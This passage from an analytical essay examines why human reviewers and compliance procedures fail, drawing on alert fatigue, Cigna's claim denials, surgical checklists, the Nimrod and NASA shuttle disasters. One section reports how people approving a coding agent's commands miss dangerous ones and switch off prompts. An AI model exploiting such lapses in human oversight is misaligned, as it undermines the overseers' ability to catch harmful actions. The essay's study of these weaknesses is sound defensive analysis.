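Approving fast-lane requests is like reading screening mammograms in some ways. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, so the radiologist decides when to stop looking, just as an approving officer does. The share of problems is also similar. Screening finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, and the fast lane in the 1,000-request example has about six risky uses per 1,000.

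But a knife in a suitcase shows up in the image, while the request file doesn't include the medical-leave letters on the shared drive. An officer who sees only the file therefore has a d' close to zero for that problem, and lowering the threshold would stop more requests without singling out the bad ones.

Identifying a knife also doesn't require a judgment of degree, whereas deciding what counts as "too much access to personal data" does. Rarity can have the opposite effect on such judgments. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items along a continuum without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people began to include milder examples in it. An officer who hardly ever sees a serious privacy problem might likewise begin to object to trivial ones. A similar effect could partly explain why ethics boards ask for changes to nearly every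 consent form, though nobody has tested this.

Feedback seems to matter a great deal. In the search experiments, Caruso and colleagues found that people's thresholds shifted more when they were told after every image whether they had been right. Approving officers seldom get this feedback, so laboratory miss rates may overstate how many problems officers overlook. Evidence from real approval work is therefore more useful, though messier.

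### Doctors and medication alerts

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unsuitable doses. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46% to 96%.

A high override rate doesn't prove carelessness, because many alerts are irrelevant. Reviewers who checked the overrides against guidelines and patient charts judged 29% to 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study. In one of these studies, by Nanji and colleagues, clinicians overrode allergy alerts and alerts about patients with weak kidneys at nearly the same rate (77% and 78%), even though the kidney alerts were far more often right. The overrides were appropriate for 92% of the allergy alerts but only 12% of the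 kidney alerts.

*Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites a study of two large medical centers where the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. Doctors were already overriding most alerts in 2004, so it isn't clear that they start out attentive and wear down.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the possible causes in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using records from 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% less likely for every five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients or visits per year made no difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over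 time. This suggests that uninformative alerts contribute more to alert fatigue than long exposure or a heavy caseload. However, yearly totals don't show how rushed a clinician was during a particular visit.

The type of alert matters too. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a hospital's mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, its warnings 54% and its reminders 1%. The hospital used different types for different kinds of problems, so the type of alert doesn't explain the whole gap.

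### People approving a coding agent's commands

A coding agent is an AI program that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Many agents ask for permission before each risky step, so the user may have to review hundreds of small requests a day. Even before AI agents, few people read or understood the permission screens that appear when they install an app, according to 2012 research cited in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026).

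The best direct test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to use its coding agent, Claude Code, in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

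The 17% of testers who caught the dangerous command early on may matter more than the later decline. Around five in six approved it even before they could have become very tired, so fatigue can't explain most of the misses. Fatigue may not be the only cause of the decline either, since people who click through prompts quickly could be more likely to reach the fiftieth.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish this result, which supported replacing most prompts with an automated check. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands. Without that figure, readers can't calculate the testers' d' and tell whether they failed to recognize the danger or demanded a lot of evidence before objecting.

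Some evidence suggests that people can't recognize a risky request when they review it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the user's review had contributed to 105. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, sometimes because users had turned off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds of them. These are reports of failures, so they don't show how often review works.

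In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% reported in Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most of the approved commands were probably safe, but the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval. Plans are easier to judge because they describe the work in words and come up less often. Users also have more reasons to reject a plan, such as preferring another approach, so the difference in rejection rates doesn't measure attention alone.

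A long run of approvals is not reliable evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A company that widened an agent's permissions because its users always clicked "yes" could be relying on approvals that users gave without really considering the requests.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two safeguards in a thought experiment. One requires a person to approve five actions, and the other requires approval for 300, nearly all routine. The person is more likely to approve the one malicious action under the second safeguard, even though it looks stricter. The signal detection model gives the same result even without fatigue, because adding routine requests lowers the share that are bad and so raises the threshold for objecting. Sending more cases to full review as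 a precaution can therefore make full review worse.

### Cigna's batch denials

The US health insurer Cigna is an extreme example of fast review, though its doctors were denying claims rather than approving them. In 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna's PxDx system compares the procedure on a medical bill with the patient's diagnosis. If the two don't match Cigna's list, the claim goes to a company doctor for denial. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off 50 claims took "all of 10 seconds".

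Cigna's doctors twice denied one claim for a $350 vitamin D test, the second time because the patient had no previously documented deficiency. The test had found a deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx covers about 50 low-cost procedures, pays 94% of the claims it checks automatically, and applies only after treatment. It also said that the software matches codes and uses no AI, that doctors can resubmit denied claims with corrected codes, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* also reports Cigna's statement that a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50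 at a time.

A limit of 50 claims fits the former doctor's description of signing 50 at once. Cigna's stronger point is that a doctor may have little to judge when the codes don't match. If so, most of the denials could be correct under its coverage rules, though neither side has published an error rate. But the doctor's signature would then add almost no protection, because nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. The review was designed as a formality and didn't become one because doctors' attention faded.

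In March 2025, a federal judge let part of a class action over PxDx proceed. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the case was still in the evidence-gathering stage in August 2026, with a trial scheduled for November 2027.

Another Cigna doctor described pressure to hurry in cases that did call for judgment. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) is about Debby Day, a medical director who reviewed requests that nurses had flagged for denial. Day read patients' records and medical studies, caught errors in the nurses' files, and cleared fewer cases than many colleagues. She said managers warned her in late 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. This is one employee's account, but it shows how a speed target can penalize the reviewer who finds the most mistakes.

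### Rarity, time pressure and deference

An organization that finds its reviewers missing problems needs to know why, because a remedy for one cause may do nothing for another.

| Cause | Likely pattern in decisions | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Problems are rare | Fewer objections to flawed and sound requests alike | Remove routine cases, make misses count for more |
| Too little time | More trouble telling flawed requests from sound ones | Fewer cases per reviewer, no speed targets |
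| Deference to a machine | Reviewers repeat the machine's mistakes | Reviewers judge before they see its recommendation |

Extra time may not help much with rare problems. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to improve the search for rare targets, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. Enforced delays did help in another experiment that Caruso and colleagues cite. Seeded test cases in risk review apply a similar idea to the bursts of frequent targets.

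The more direct solution is to remove routine cases from the reviewer's pile, but then something else has to keep those cases safe. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that Claude Code's users saw 84% fewer permission prompts when the agent could act freely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off area of the computer. This arrangement is safe only if someone has set up the sandbox correctly.

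A reviewer rushing to meet a quota may skip the folder list or the test results, which lowers d'. Reminding such reviewers how much harm a miss can do might make them object more often, but they would still be guessing. They need fewer cases or more colleagues. A reviewer who refuses to hurry will cause delays instead, and code reviews at Meta have become less timely.

**Deference.** Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without properly looking for evidence against it. An officer who opens a request that the intake software marked "low risk" may read the file as confirmation of that rating. The effect of this bias is hard to separate from the effect of rarity, because good software makes few mistakes. If 1% of its ratings are wrong, an officer with a d' of 2 who follows the equal-cost policy will miss 90% of the errors even without automation bias.

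The evidence from hospitals and Cigna doesn't separate automation bias from other causes either. Cigna's doctors signed the denials that their software proposed, but prescribing doctors overrode most of their software's warnings. If doctors were simply deferring to machines, the prescribing doctors would have followed the warnings. In both cases, the doctors did what allowed them to finish the task quickly.

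An organization could test whether officers defer too much to the software by giving two groups the same flawed request and showing only one group the software's "low risk" rating. If the officers who see the rating object much less often, they are relying on it too heavily. The organization could then hide the rating until officers have recorded their own judgment. That would take more of their time, so it would work badly alongside a speed target.

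## How paperwork comes to replace review

Even with plenty of time, an approving officer can fail to review a request by checking only that the required documents exist, not the AI use they describe. Suppose the document-search team attaches a completed privacy assessment. The officer confirms that it is attached, and an internal auditor later confirms that the officer did so. The file is complete, but nobody has opened the shared drive that holds the medical-leave letters. Critics call this compliance theater, meaning procedures and documents that display oversight without affecting what anyone builds or releases.

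### From a vague duty to a finished file

The best-known explanation of how paperwork comes to replace review is from the sociologist Lauren Edelman (2016), whose book *Working Law* examines how US employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Act banned discrimination at work but, as Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains, did not clearly define it, so employers could not be sure whether they were complying.

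Employers responded to civil rights law with measures that outsiders could see, such as anti-discrimination policies, equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which Edelman calls "symbolic structures". Lawyers and personnel managers recommended them to other employers, until a company without them looked negligent. Judges then began to treat the structures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, often without asking how well they worked. In 1998, for example, the US Supreme Court gave employers a defense against some harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the remedies the employer offered. Employers commonly rely on a written policy and a complaint procedure to show that care.

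In Edelman's account, a symbolic structure such as a grievance procedure can impress a judge and also help employees. But Edelman expects such structures to serve the law's purpose less well when the law is vague, regulates procedures more than results and is weakly enforced. Many AI rules fit that description, because a duty to "assess impacts" or "ensure human oversight" doesn't specify what counts as a good enough assessment or overseer.

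The evidence for the early steps is solid. Edelman's *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990) traced personnel practices in 52 organizations and linked the spread of formal protections for employees to the civil rights laws of the 1960s. A 1992 article used a survey of 346 organizations to model the spread of equal-opportunity offices and rules. For the last step, Edelman and four colleagues analyzed 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' structures. None of these studies measured how much discrimination continued in organizations with these structures, so they are stronger evidence that courts accepted the structures as proof of compliance than that the structures were ineffective.

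Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors can't watch everything an organization does, so they inspect its system of controls instead. The organization then arranges its work to leave records that an auditor can inspect. Sometimes the records have little to do with the real work, and sometimes staff change the work to produce better records. Power drew on British examples, including hospitals, universities and company accounts. The book interprets a trend and doesn't measure how often audits fail, but it explains why a second layer of checking may add little. In the document-search case, the internal auditor tests whether the officer followed the procedure and finds that the officer did.

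The legal scholar Ari Waldman applied Edelman's theory to privacy. In the article *Privacy Law's False Promise* and the book *Industry Unbound* (2021), Waldman argues that technology companies meet broad privacy duties with policies, training records and impact assessments, which regulators may accept as compliance. Vendors sell software that turns the law into a list of tasks, so the engineers who build the software may end up deciding what the law requires in practice. Waldman draws on internal documents and interviews with scores of people in the industry, which are good evidence of how the work gets done inside those companies but can't show how common the pattern is.

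### Surgical checklists in eight hospitals and in Ontario

Surgery offers a more direct test because researchers can compare the paperwork with patient deaths. The World Health Organization (WHO) designed a 19-item checklist that operating teams go through aloud at three points, confirming details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested it in eight hospitals in eight countries. Ontario's health ministry then required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, and *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared results before and after hospitals adopted one.

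| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Patients or operations before / after | 3,733 / 3,955 | 109,341 / 106,370 |
| Deaths before / after | 1.5% / 0.8% | 0.71% / 0.65% |
| Complications before / after | 11.0% / 7.0% | 3.86% / 3.82% |
| Measured compliance | Staff took all six tracked safety steps for 57% of patients, up from 34% | Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010 |

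Ontario's drop in deaths could easily be chance. If it was real, it amounted to about 60 fewer deaths in three months, and the data rule out anything close to the near-halving in the eight hospitals. Yet Ontario's hospitals reported almost perfect compliance, while compliance in the eight was patchy. The two compliance measures aren't equivalent, since one counts safety steps and the other counts uses of the checklist.

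One explanation is that many Ontario teams completed the form without having the conversation it was meant to prompt. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, took this view in an editorial published with the study, and The Hospitalist reported his remarks under the headline *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues also considered poor adherence as an explanation. They noted that Ontario had not required formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals used an educational program or other special measure.

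Other studies give reason to distrust self-reported figures. *Compliance with the World Health Organization’s surgical safety checklist* reports that health facilities in Ethiopia said 81% of their checklists were complete, but auditors who pulled patients' charts found that 60.8% were. About a third of the operations had no checklist, so only 41% had a complete one. In Colorado, hospitals described checklists as standard practice, but a statewide survey suggested that staff used them inconsistently. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) therefore sent trained observers into operating rooms for *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*.

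Checklist use can also fade quickly. *Implementation of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist in an Ethiopian Referral Hospital* found checklists for 41 of 46 operations in May 2012, soon after staff training, but for only 7 of 38 in November. The missing forms made the decline visible. A hospital that had to publish its completion rate would have had a reason to keep filling in the forms even if staff stopped doing the checks, which might have hidden the decline.

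But the Ontario result doesn't prove that staff there completed the checklists only for show. The checklist may be less effective than the first study suggested. That study had no control group, and staff may have been more careful just because they knew researchers were watching. Ontario also started with far fewer deaths and complications, partly because most of its operations were day surgery.

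Data from a Dutch hospital may support the theater explanation less strongly than they first appear to. Staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations. The odds of death fell by about three-quarters for those patients and didn't fall for patients with a partly completed checklist. But teams are more likely to leave a checklist unfinished in an emergency, when the patient is already in more danger, and Urbach and colleagues think such differences explain much of the gap.

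### The Nimrod safety case

The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, is a clear example of a review that produced documents but missed the danger. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refueling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely reached a very hot air pipe. The pipe and the refueling equipment had been on the aircraft for decades.

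The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, to investigate the crash. The Nimrod Review (2009) found that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case between 2001 and 2005 that should have identified the fire risk. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the crash.

BAE Systems had presented its part of the work as finished while leaving more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", and had not told its customer how many hazards were in either category. The ministry's project team had a fairly junior person manage the task and didn't involve enough of the people who operated the aircraft. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported sign-off without having read BAE's reports. Each organization did something that looked like a check, and each could take some comfort from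 the others' involvement.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. If everyone already believes an aircraft is safe, writing the safety case just documents that belief. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that their writers would look for dangers. He also recommended keeping them short and "home-grown", meaning written by people who know the system.

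Because the Nimrod Review began with a crash, it naturally found failures, and it can't show how many other safety cases were equally poor. Its value is in the detail. Anyone could have seen that the work was incomplete by counting the open hazards, without knowing anything about aircraft. An AI review file can have the same flaw if it lists "exposure of personal data" as a risk, gives "further analysis recommended" as the response, and is signed as approved.

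### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, follows Edelman's sequence closely. It covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. Employers that use it must hire an independent auditor every year to compare the software's results by sex and by race or ethnicity, post a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law sets no limit on the gap between groups, so an employer whose audit shows a large one complies by publishing it, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

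For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can know whether the roughly 95% of employers without an audit report broke the law. The law applies only if the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score 40% of the weight, and the interview and work experience 30% each, is covered. If it swaps the weights of the score and the interview, it is no longer covered, even though the software is the same. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies, much as US agencies decide whether an AI output is a "principal basis" for a decision. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey,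 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8, the level at which US regulators traditionally suspect discrimination. An impact ratio divides one group's selection or scoring rate by that of the most favored group. But auditors told the same research team in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8 for some group, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. Withholding a bad result could be rational, because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while publishing it could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

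Even an honest audit may not reveal much. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

City officials might have corrected for all this by examining the audits closely. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported on how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law over its first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential problems. The department could have used its workbook for such reviews and consulted the city's technology office, but it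 did neither. Complaints couldn't make up for the weak reviews, because 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

Some of the 17 potential violations may turn out not to be violations. But both sets of officials read the same documents, so hidden evidence can't explain the gap between their findings. Most employers in the 2024 study had produced no visible paperwork, so this case differs somewhat from the failure Edelman describes. The law let employers decide whether they were covered, and the city barely checked the few who said they were.

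Enforcement may now be improving. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to use interviews and software demonstrations where appropriate. These could show how much weight recruiters actually give a score. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained staff, money and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

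### Impact assessments for AI

An AI impact assessment is a structured attempt to work out, usually before release, whom a system could harm and how to prevent that harm. Researchers had counted 38 methods for doing this by 2021. But *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) points out that the designers of these methods rarely publish evaluations of them, so there is little evidence that they work.

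Most existing evaluations measure people's opinions of the documents. Bogucka and colleagues used their own template to produce a report on an AI meeting assistant and showed it to eight practitioners and five compliance experts, who found it more complete than a conventional report. In an experiment they cite, students played roles in an organization, and the choice of template affected which risks they saw and whom they held responsible, which is a reason to take a template's wording seriously. Neither study tested whether an assessment made any product safer. The Australian pilot comes closer, because officials reported changes to their projects, but it didn't measure whether those changes reduced any risk.

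In a 2008 article, the legal scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan compared two US departments that planned to put radio chips in travel documents. The same law required both to assess the effect on privacy. The State Department published a cursory assessment and proposed passports with unencrypted personal data on the chip. It changed the proposal only after heavy public criticism. The Department of Homeland Security produced a detailed assessment and chose a chip that carried only an identification number. Bamberger and Mulligan credit its senior privacy officer, the privacy experts inside the program and outside scrutiny. Two cases are too few to show which of these mattered most, but they show that the same legal duty can produce either a formality or a real review.

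Article 27 of the EU AI Act will soon require some organizations that use high-risk AI to assess its impact on fundamental rights before they start using it. The rule covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The organization must describe who may be affected, the likely harms and its plans for human oversight, and send a completed template to a national authority. It does not have to wait for approval, and Article 27 sets no level of risk at which it must abandon the project.

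Russo Botero and Scott (2025), in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, worry that this self-assessment will encourage a "tick box culture". They want organizations to consult affected people and outside experts, record how they dealt with objections and keep open the option of not using the system. Their report, prepared for a Spanish consumer federation, is a forecast, because the EU has postponed Article 27 along with other high-risk rules. The template also has some value, because an official who has to name the affected groups may notice one that nobody had considered, and the authority will have a document to compare with events if something goes wrong. But if authorities mainly check whether the templates have been submitted, all of Edelman's conditions will be met.

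### Procedures that changed the work

The strongest challenge to the pessimistic view also comes from Bamberger and Mulligan, who interviewed leading corporate privacy officers in the United States, Germany, Britain, France and Spain for *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They found the most developed practices in the United States and Germany, where privacy officers tended to have real influence and worked with product design teams. In countries where regulators put more emphasis on detailed filing requirements, officers spent more of their effort on compliance documents.

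On Edelman's theory, vague US privacy laws should have encouraged symbolic compliance. Bamberger and Mulligan argue that the vagueness helped privacy officers, because the Federal Trade Commission could punish conduct that no rule had specifically banned. A company couldn't protect itself by completing a checklist, so it needed someone who could anticipate what the regulator and the public would object to. Vague duties therefore seem dangerous mainly when nobody with power checks the results.

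The obvious weakness of these interviews is that respected privacy officers were describing their own programs. Waldman followed up by interviewing engineers and other technologists, and found that privacy barely figured in much of their design work. Both accounts could be accurate if privacy officers influence executives but not the people writing the code. So to find out whether a review affects an AI product, it is better to ask its engineers what they changed than to ask the head of AI governance.

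Some surgical checklist programs also have better evidence than the original study provided. Two Norwegian hospitals introduced the WHO checklist to different surgical departments in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations. The overall drop in deaths was not statistically significant. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a voluntary program that helped them adapt the checklist and train their teams. Their death rate after surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013, while the rate at the state's other 44 hospitals rose from 3.50% to 3.71%.

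Hospitals that volunteer for a long program and finish it may be better managed anyway, so the South Carolina gap probably overstates what the program achieved. The US Department of Veterans Affairs is a useful comparison because its program was national. It prepared each hospital for about two months, trained surgeons, anesthesiologists and nurses together for a day in how to challenge one another, and followed up with calls for a year. The teams used checklists to guide briefings before and after operations. Deaths fell by 18% at the 74 hospitals that had been trained and by 7% at the 34 that hadn't yet. Hospitals weren't trained in random order, but the result suggests that a program imposed from above doesn't have to become a formality.

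The effect of a checklist is hard to separate from the effect of the teamwork around it. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes this debate and notes that the eight hospitals in the first study improved without completing every item. A follow-up, *Changes in safety attitude and relationship to decreased postoperative morbidity and mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2011), found that complications fell more where clinicians' views of teamwork and safety improved more, although a correlation across eight hospitals is weak evidence.

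The most consistent difference between the successful programs and the failures was who took part and what they could still change. A nurse who learns during a briefing that the patient is allergic to an antibiotic can stop the team from giving it. The Homeland Security privacy staff could influence the chip before manufacturing began. The Nimrod's safety case came decades after the design, and its writers involved too few of the people who operated the aircraft. Research on Edelman's original subject fits this pattern. The sociologists Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly studied 708 US workplaces over three decades and found that diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Making a person or committee responsible for progress did considerably more.

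In each of these failures, the people in charge also judged the procedure by its own records. Ontario published completion rates, and New York's officials looked at posted audits without asking how employers used the software. Better forms would not have fixed this, and a language model can now fill in a form without anyone thinking about the questions. For the document-search assistant, a short meeting between the approving officer and the person who manages the shared drive would probably do more than a longer privacy template, if it happens before the software indexes the files. The manager may know about the medical-leave letters, and the officer can refuse to approve the assistant until someone has moved them.

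## How a run of safe outcomes loosens the rules

An approving officer can read every file, talk to the right people and still apply a standard that has loosened. Suppose the agency forbids search assistants to show anyone a colleague's personnel records. One assistant shows an employee a colleague's training certificate, and no harm follows. The officer looks into it, decides that training records are a tolerable exception and approves the next assistant on that basis. When that assistant shows a manager the wrong person's performance review, the officer considers whether this is much worse than showing a training certificate instead of checking it against the original rule.

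The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept departures from a standard because none has yet caused a disaster. Vaughan set out the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986, after years of damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Challenger broke apart soon after liftoff, killing all seven astronauts.

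### The O-ring reviews

The shuttle's two boosters were stacks of steel segments. At each joint, a rubber O-ring kept burning gas inside, with a second ring behind it as a backup. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes how both reacted when it did.

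| Flight | What inspectors found afterward | How NASA and Thiokol responded |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Nobody raised it at the next flight's top-level review |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | They accepted that later flights might have some erosion |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Soot had passed primary rings, and heat had reached a secondary ring for the first time | They called the condition "acceptable" |
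| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the secondary ring had lost 0.032 | NASA imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |

The original design allowed for no ring erosion, but the review after 41-B changed that standard. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed, which left a margin of about 5%. Engineers could now read any damage below 0.090 inches as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted.

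The ring from 51-B had lost nearly twice the supposed maximum. Engineers concluded that it had never been seated properly and that putty in the joint had hidden the leak during a pressure test before launch, so they raised the test pressure from 100 to 200 pounds per square inch. This was a reasonable fix for an unseated ring, but both organizations knew that the stronger test blew more holes in the putty, through which gas reached the rings. The share of flights with damage in the booster's nozzle joints was 12% at the original test pressure of 50, 56% at 100, and 88% at 200.

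A launch constraint is supposed to hold up launches until engineers fix the problem or show that it won't recur on the next flight. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, said it meant presenting the latest data at each review to confirm that the damage was still within past experience. Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in December 1985, while its engineers were still looking for a solution. Asked by the commission why he had proposed this, Thiokol's Brian Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it." NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed five days before Challenger's launch. Mulloy said the listing was an error.

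Senior officials saw much less of the evidence. After 51-C, which had flown in the coldest weather so far, an 18-page briefing warned that cold made gas more likely to get past a primary ring. By the top-level review, the briefing had shrunk to one page, which didn't mention temperature. One of its reasons for accepting the risk was the backup ring, although NASA had officially decided in December 1982 that it couldn't count on that ring.

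### Following the rules under pressure

Vaughan first suspected that NASA's managers had broken rules to stay on schedule. According to the study-guide publisher SuperSummary, Vaughan abandoned this hypothesis during research that drew on 122,000 pages of NASA records. The people making the decisions had considered them normal, even though they looked deviant to outsiders.

Vaughan explains in *System Effects*, a later chapter on both shuttle accidents, that the warnings were hard to interpret at the time. A flight with a damaged ring was often followed by one with little or no damage, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. An unusually bad result seemed to come from circumstances unlikely to recur. Once damage became frequent, it looked like ordinary wear. NASA did stop flying for problems that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. Engineers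 also challenged one another's analyses in formal reviews, and people who had completed all the steps believed they had done everything possible for safety.

The Rogers Commission put more weight on managers' failures. It found that they had played down the joint problems in briefings, not passed warnings upward and accepted growing risk because they "got away with it last time". The best evidence of pressure is a telephone conference the night before the launch. Thiokol's engineers recommended a delay because of the cold. Mulloy objected to their proposed temperature limit, asking "when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's managers then talked privately, voted without the engineers and reversed the recommendation.

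Vaughan accepts that pressure mattered. In her account, NASA's dependence on Congress for money had made schedule and cost count alongside engineering, and employees took this for granted when they judged risks. Pressure can explain why managers wanted to launch that night, but the engineers had so little to oppose them with because of the earlier reviews. NASA and Thiokol had classified erosion as acceptable, so they had not made better data on cold weather a priority, and the engineers had to prove that launching was unsafe instead of the managers having to prove it was safe.

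Psych Safety, a website on workplace safety, goes a little too far in summarizing Vaughan's finding as "no rules were broken". NASA's procedures required launch constraints to be reported to a higher level of management, and the Rogers Commission found that this one apparently hadn't been. But one missed report can't explain four years of decisions that passed through official reviews. Stricter enforcement would have helped only a little, because the existing rules let managers accept the damage.

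### Columbia

After the Challenger accident, NASA moved the responsible managers to other jobs or let them retire early, rewrote its review procedures and created a new safety office. These changes did not prevent another fatal accident, which suggests that a few managers were not the main problem. On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank had struck the wing during launch.

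The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes a history much like that of the O-rings. The design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the shuttle. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged the shuttle's heat shield, and workers had to replace more than 300 tiles. Over the following years, NASA began to treat foam strikes as a maintenance issue and described them as "in-family", meaning within its past experience.

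The largest pieces came from a foam ramp where the shuttle joined the tank. In October 2002, one of these pieces damaged a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have required someone to resolve it or show it was harmless before the next launch. NASA had given every earlier ramp loss it knew about that classification. This time, managers assigned an "action" to find the cause, with a deadline after the next launch. They later postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight.

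The foam history fits Vaughan's theory better than Challenger does in one respect, because the board found no series of increasingly alarmed warnings about foam before Columbia's last flight. Thiokol's engineers had written such memos before Challenger, including Roger Boisjoly's July 1985 warning that a joint failure could kill the crew. Columbia's engineers did ask for pictures of the damage after the foam strike, but managers wanted them to show a "mandatory need" first, which was hard to do without the pictures.

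Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that a person playing Russian roulette knows the next shot might be fatal, whereas NASA's managers had persuaded themselves that the next flight wouldn't be. Reminding people to take safety seriously therefore won't help if they think they already do.

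The board's agreement with Vaughan doesn't independently confirm her theory, since she worked on its staff and wrote the published chapter comparing the accidents. Both cases also come from the same agency, and investigators chose them because they ended in disaster. Shuttles flew with many known faults that never caused an accident, so the two cases can't show how often accepting a fault leads to one.

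### What 24 safe flights can show

Challenger's last flight was the shuttle program's 25th. The previous 24 had all returned safely, but that was weak evidence of how large the risk was.

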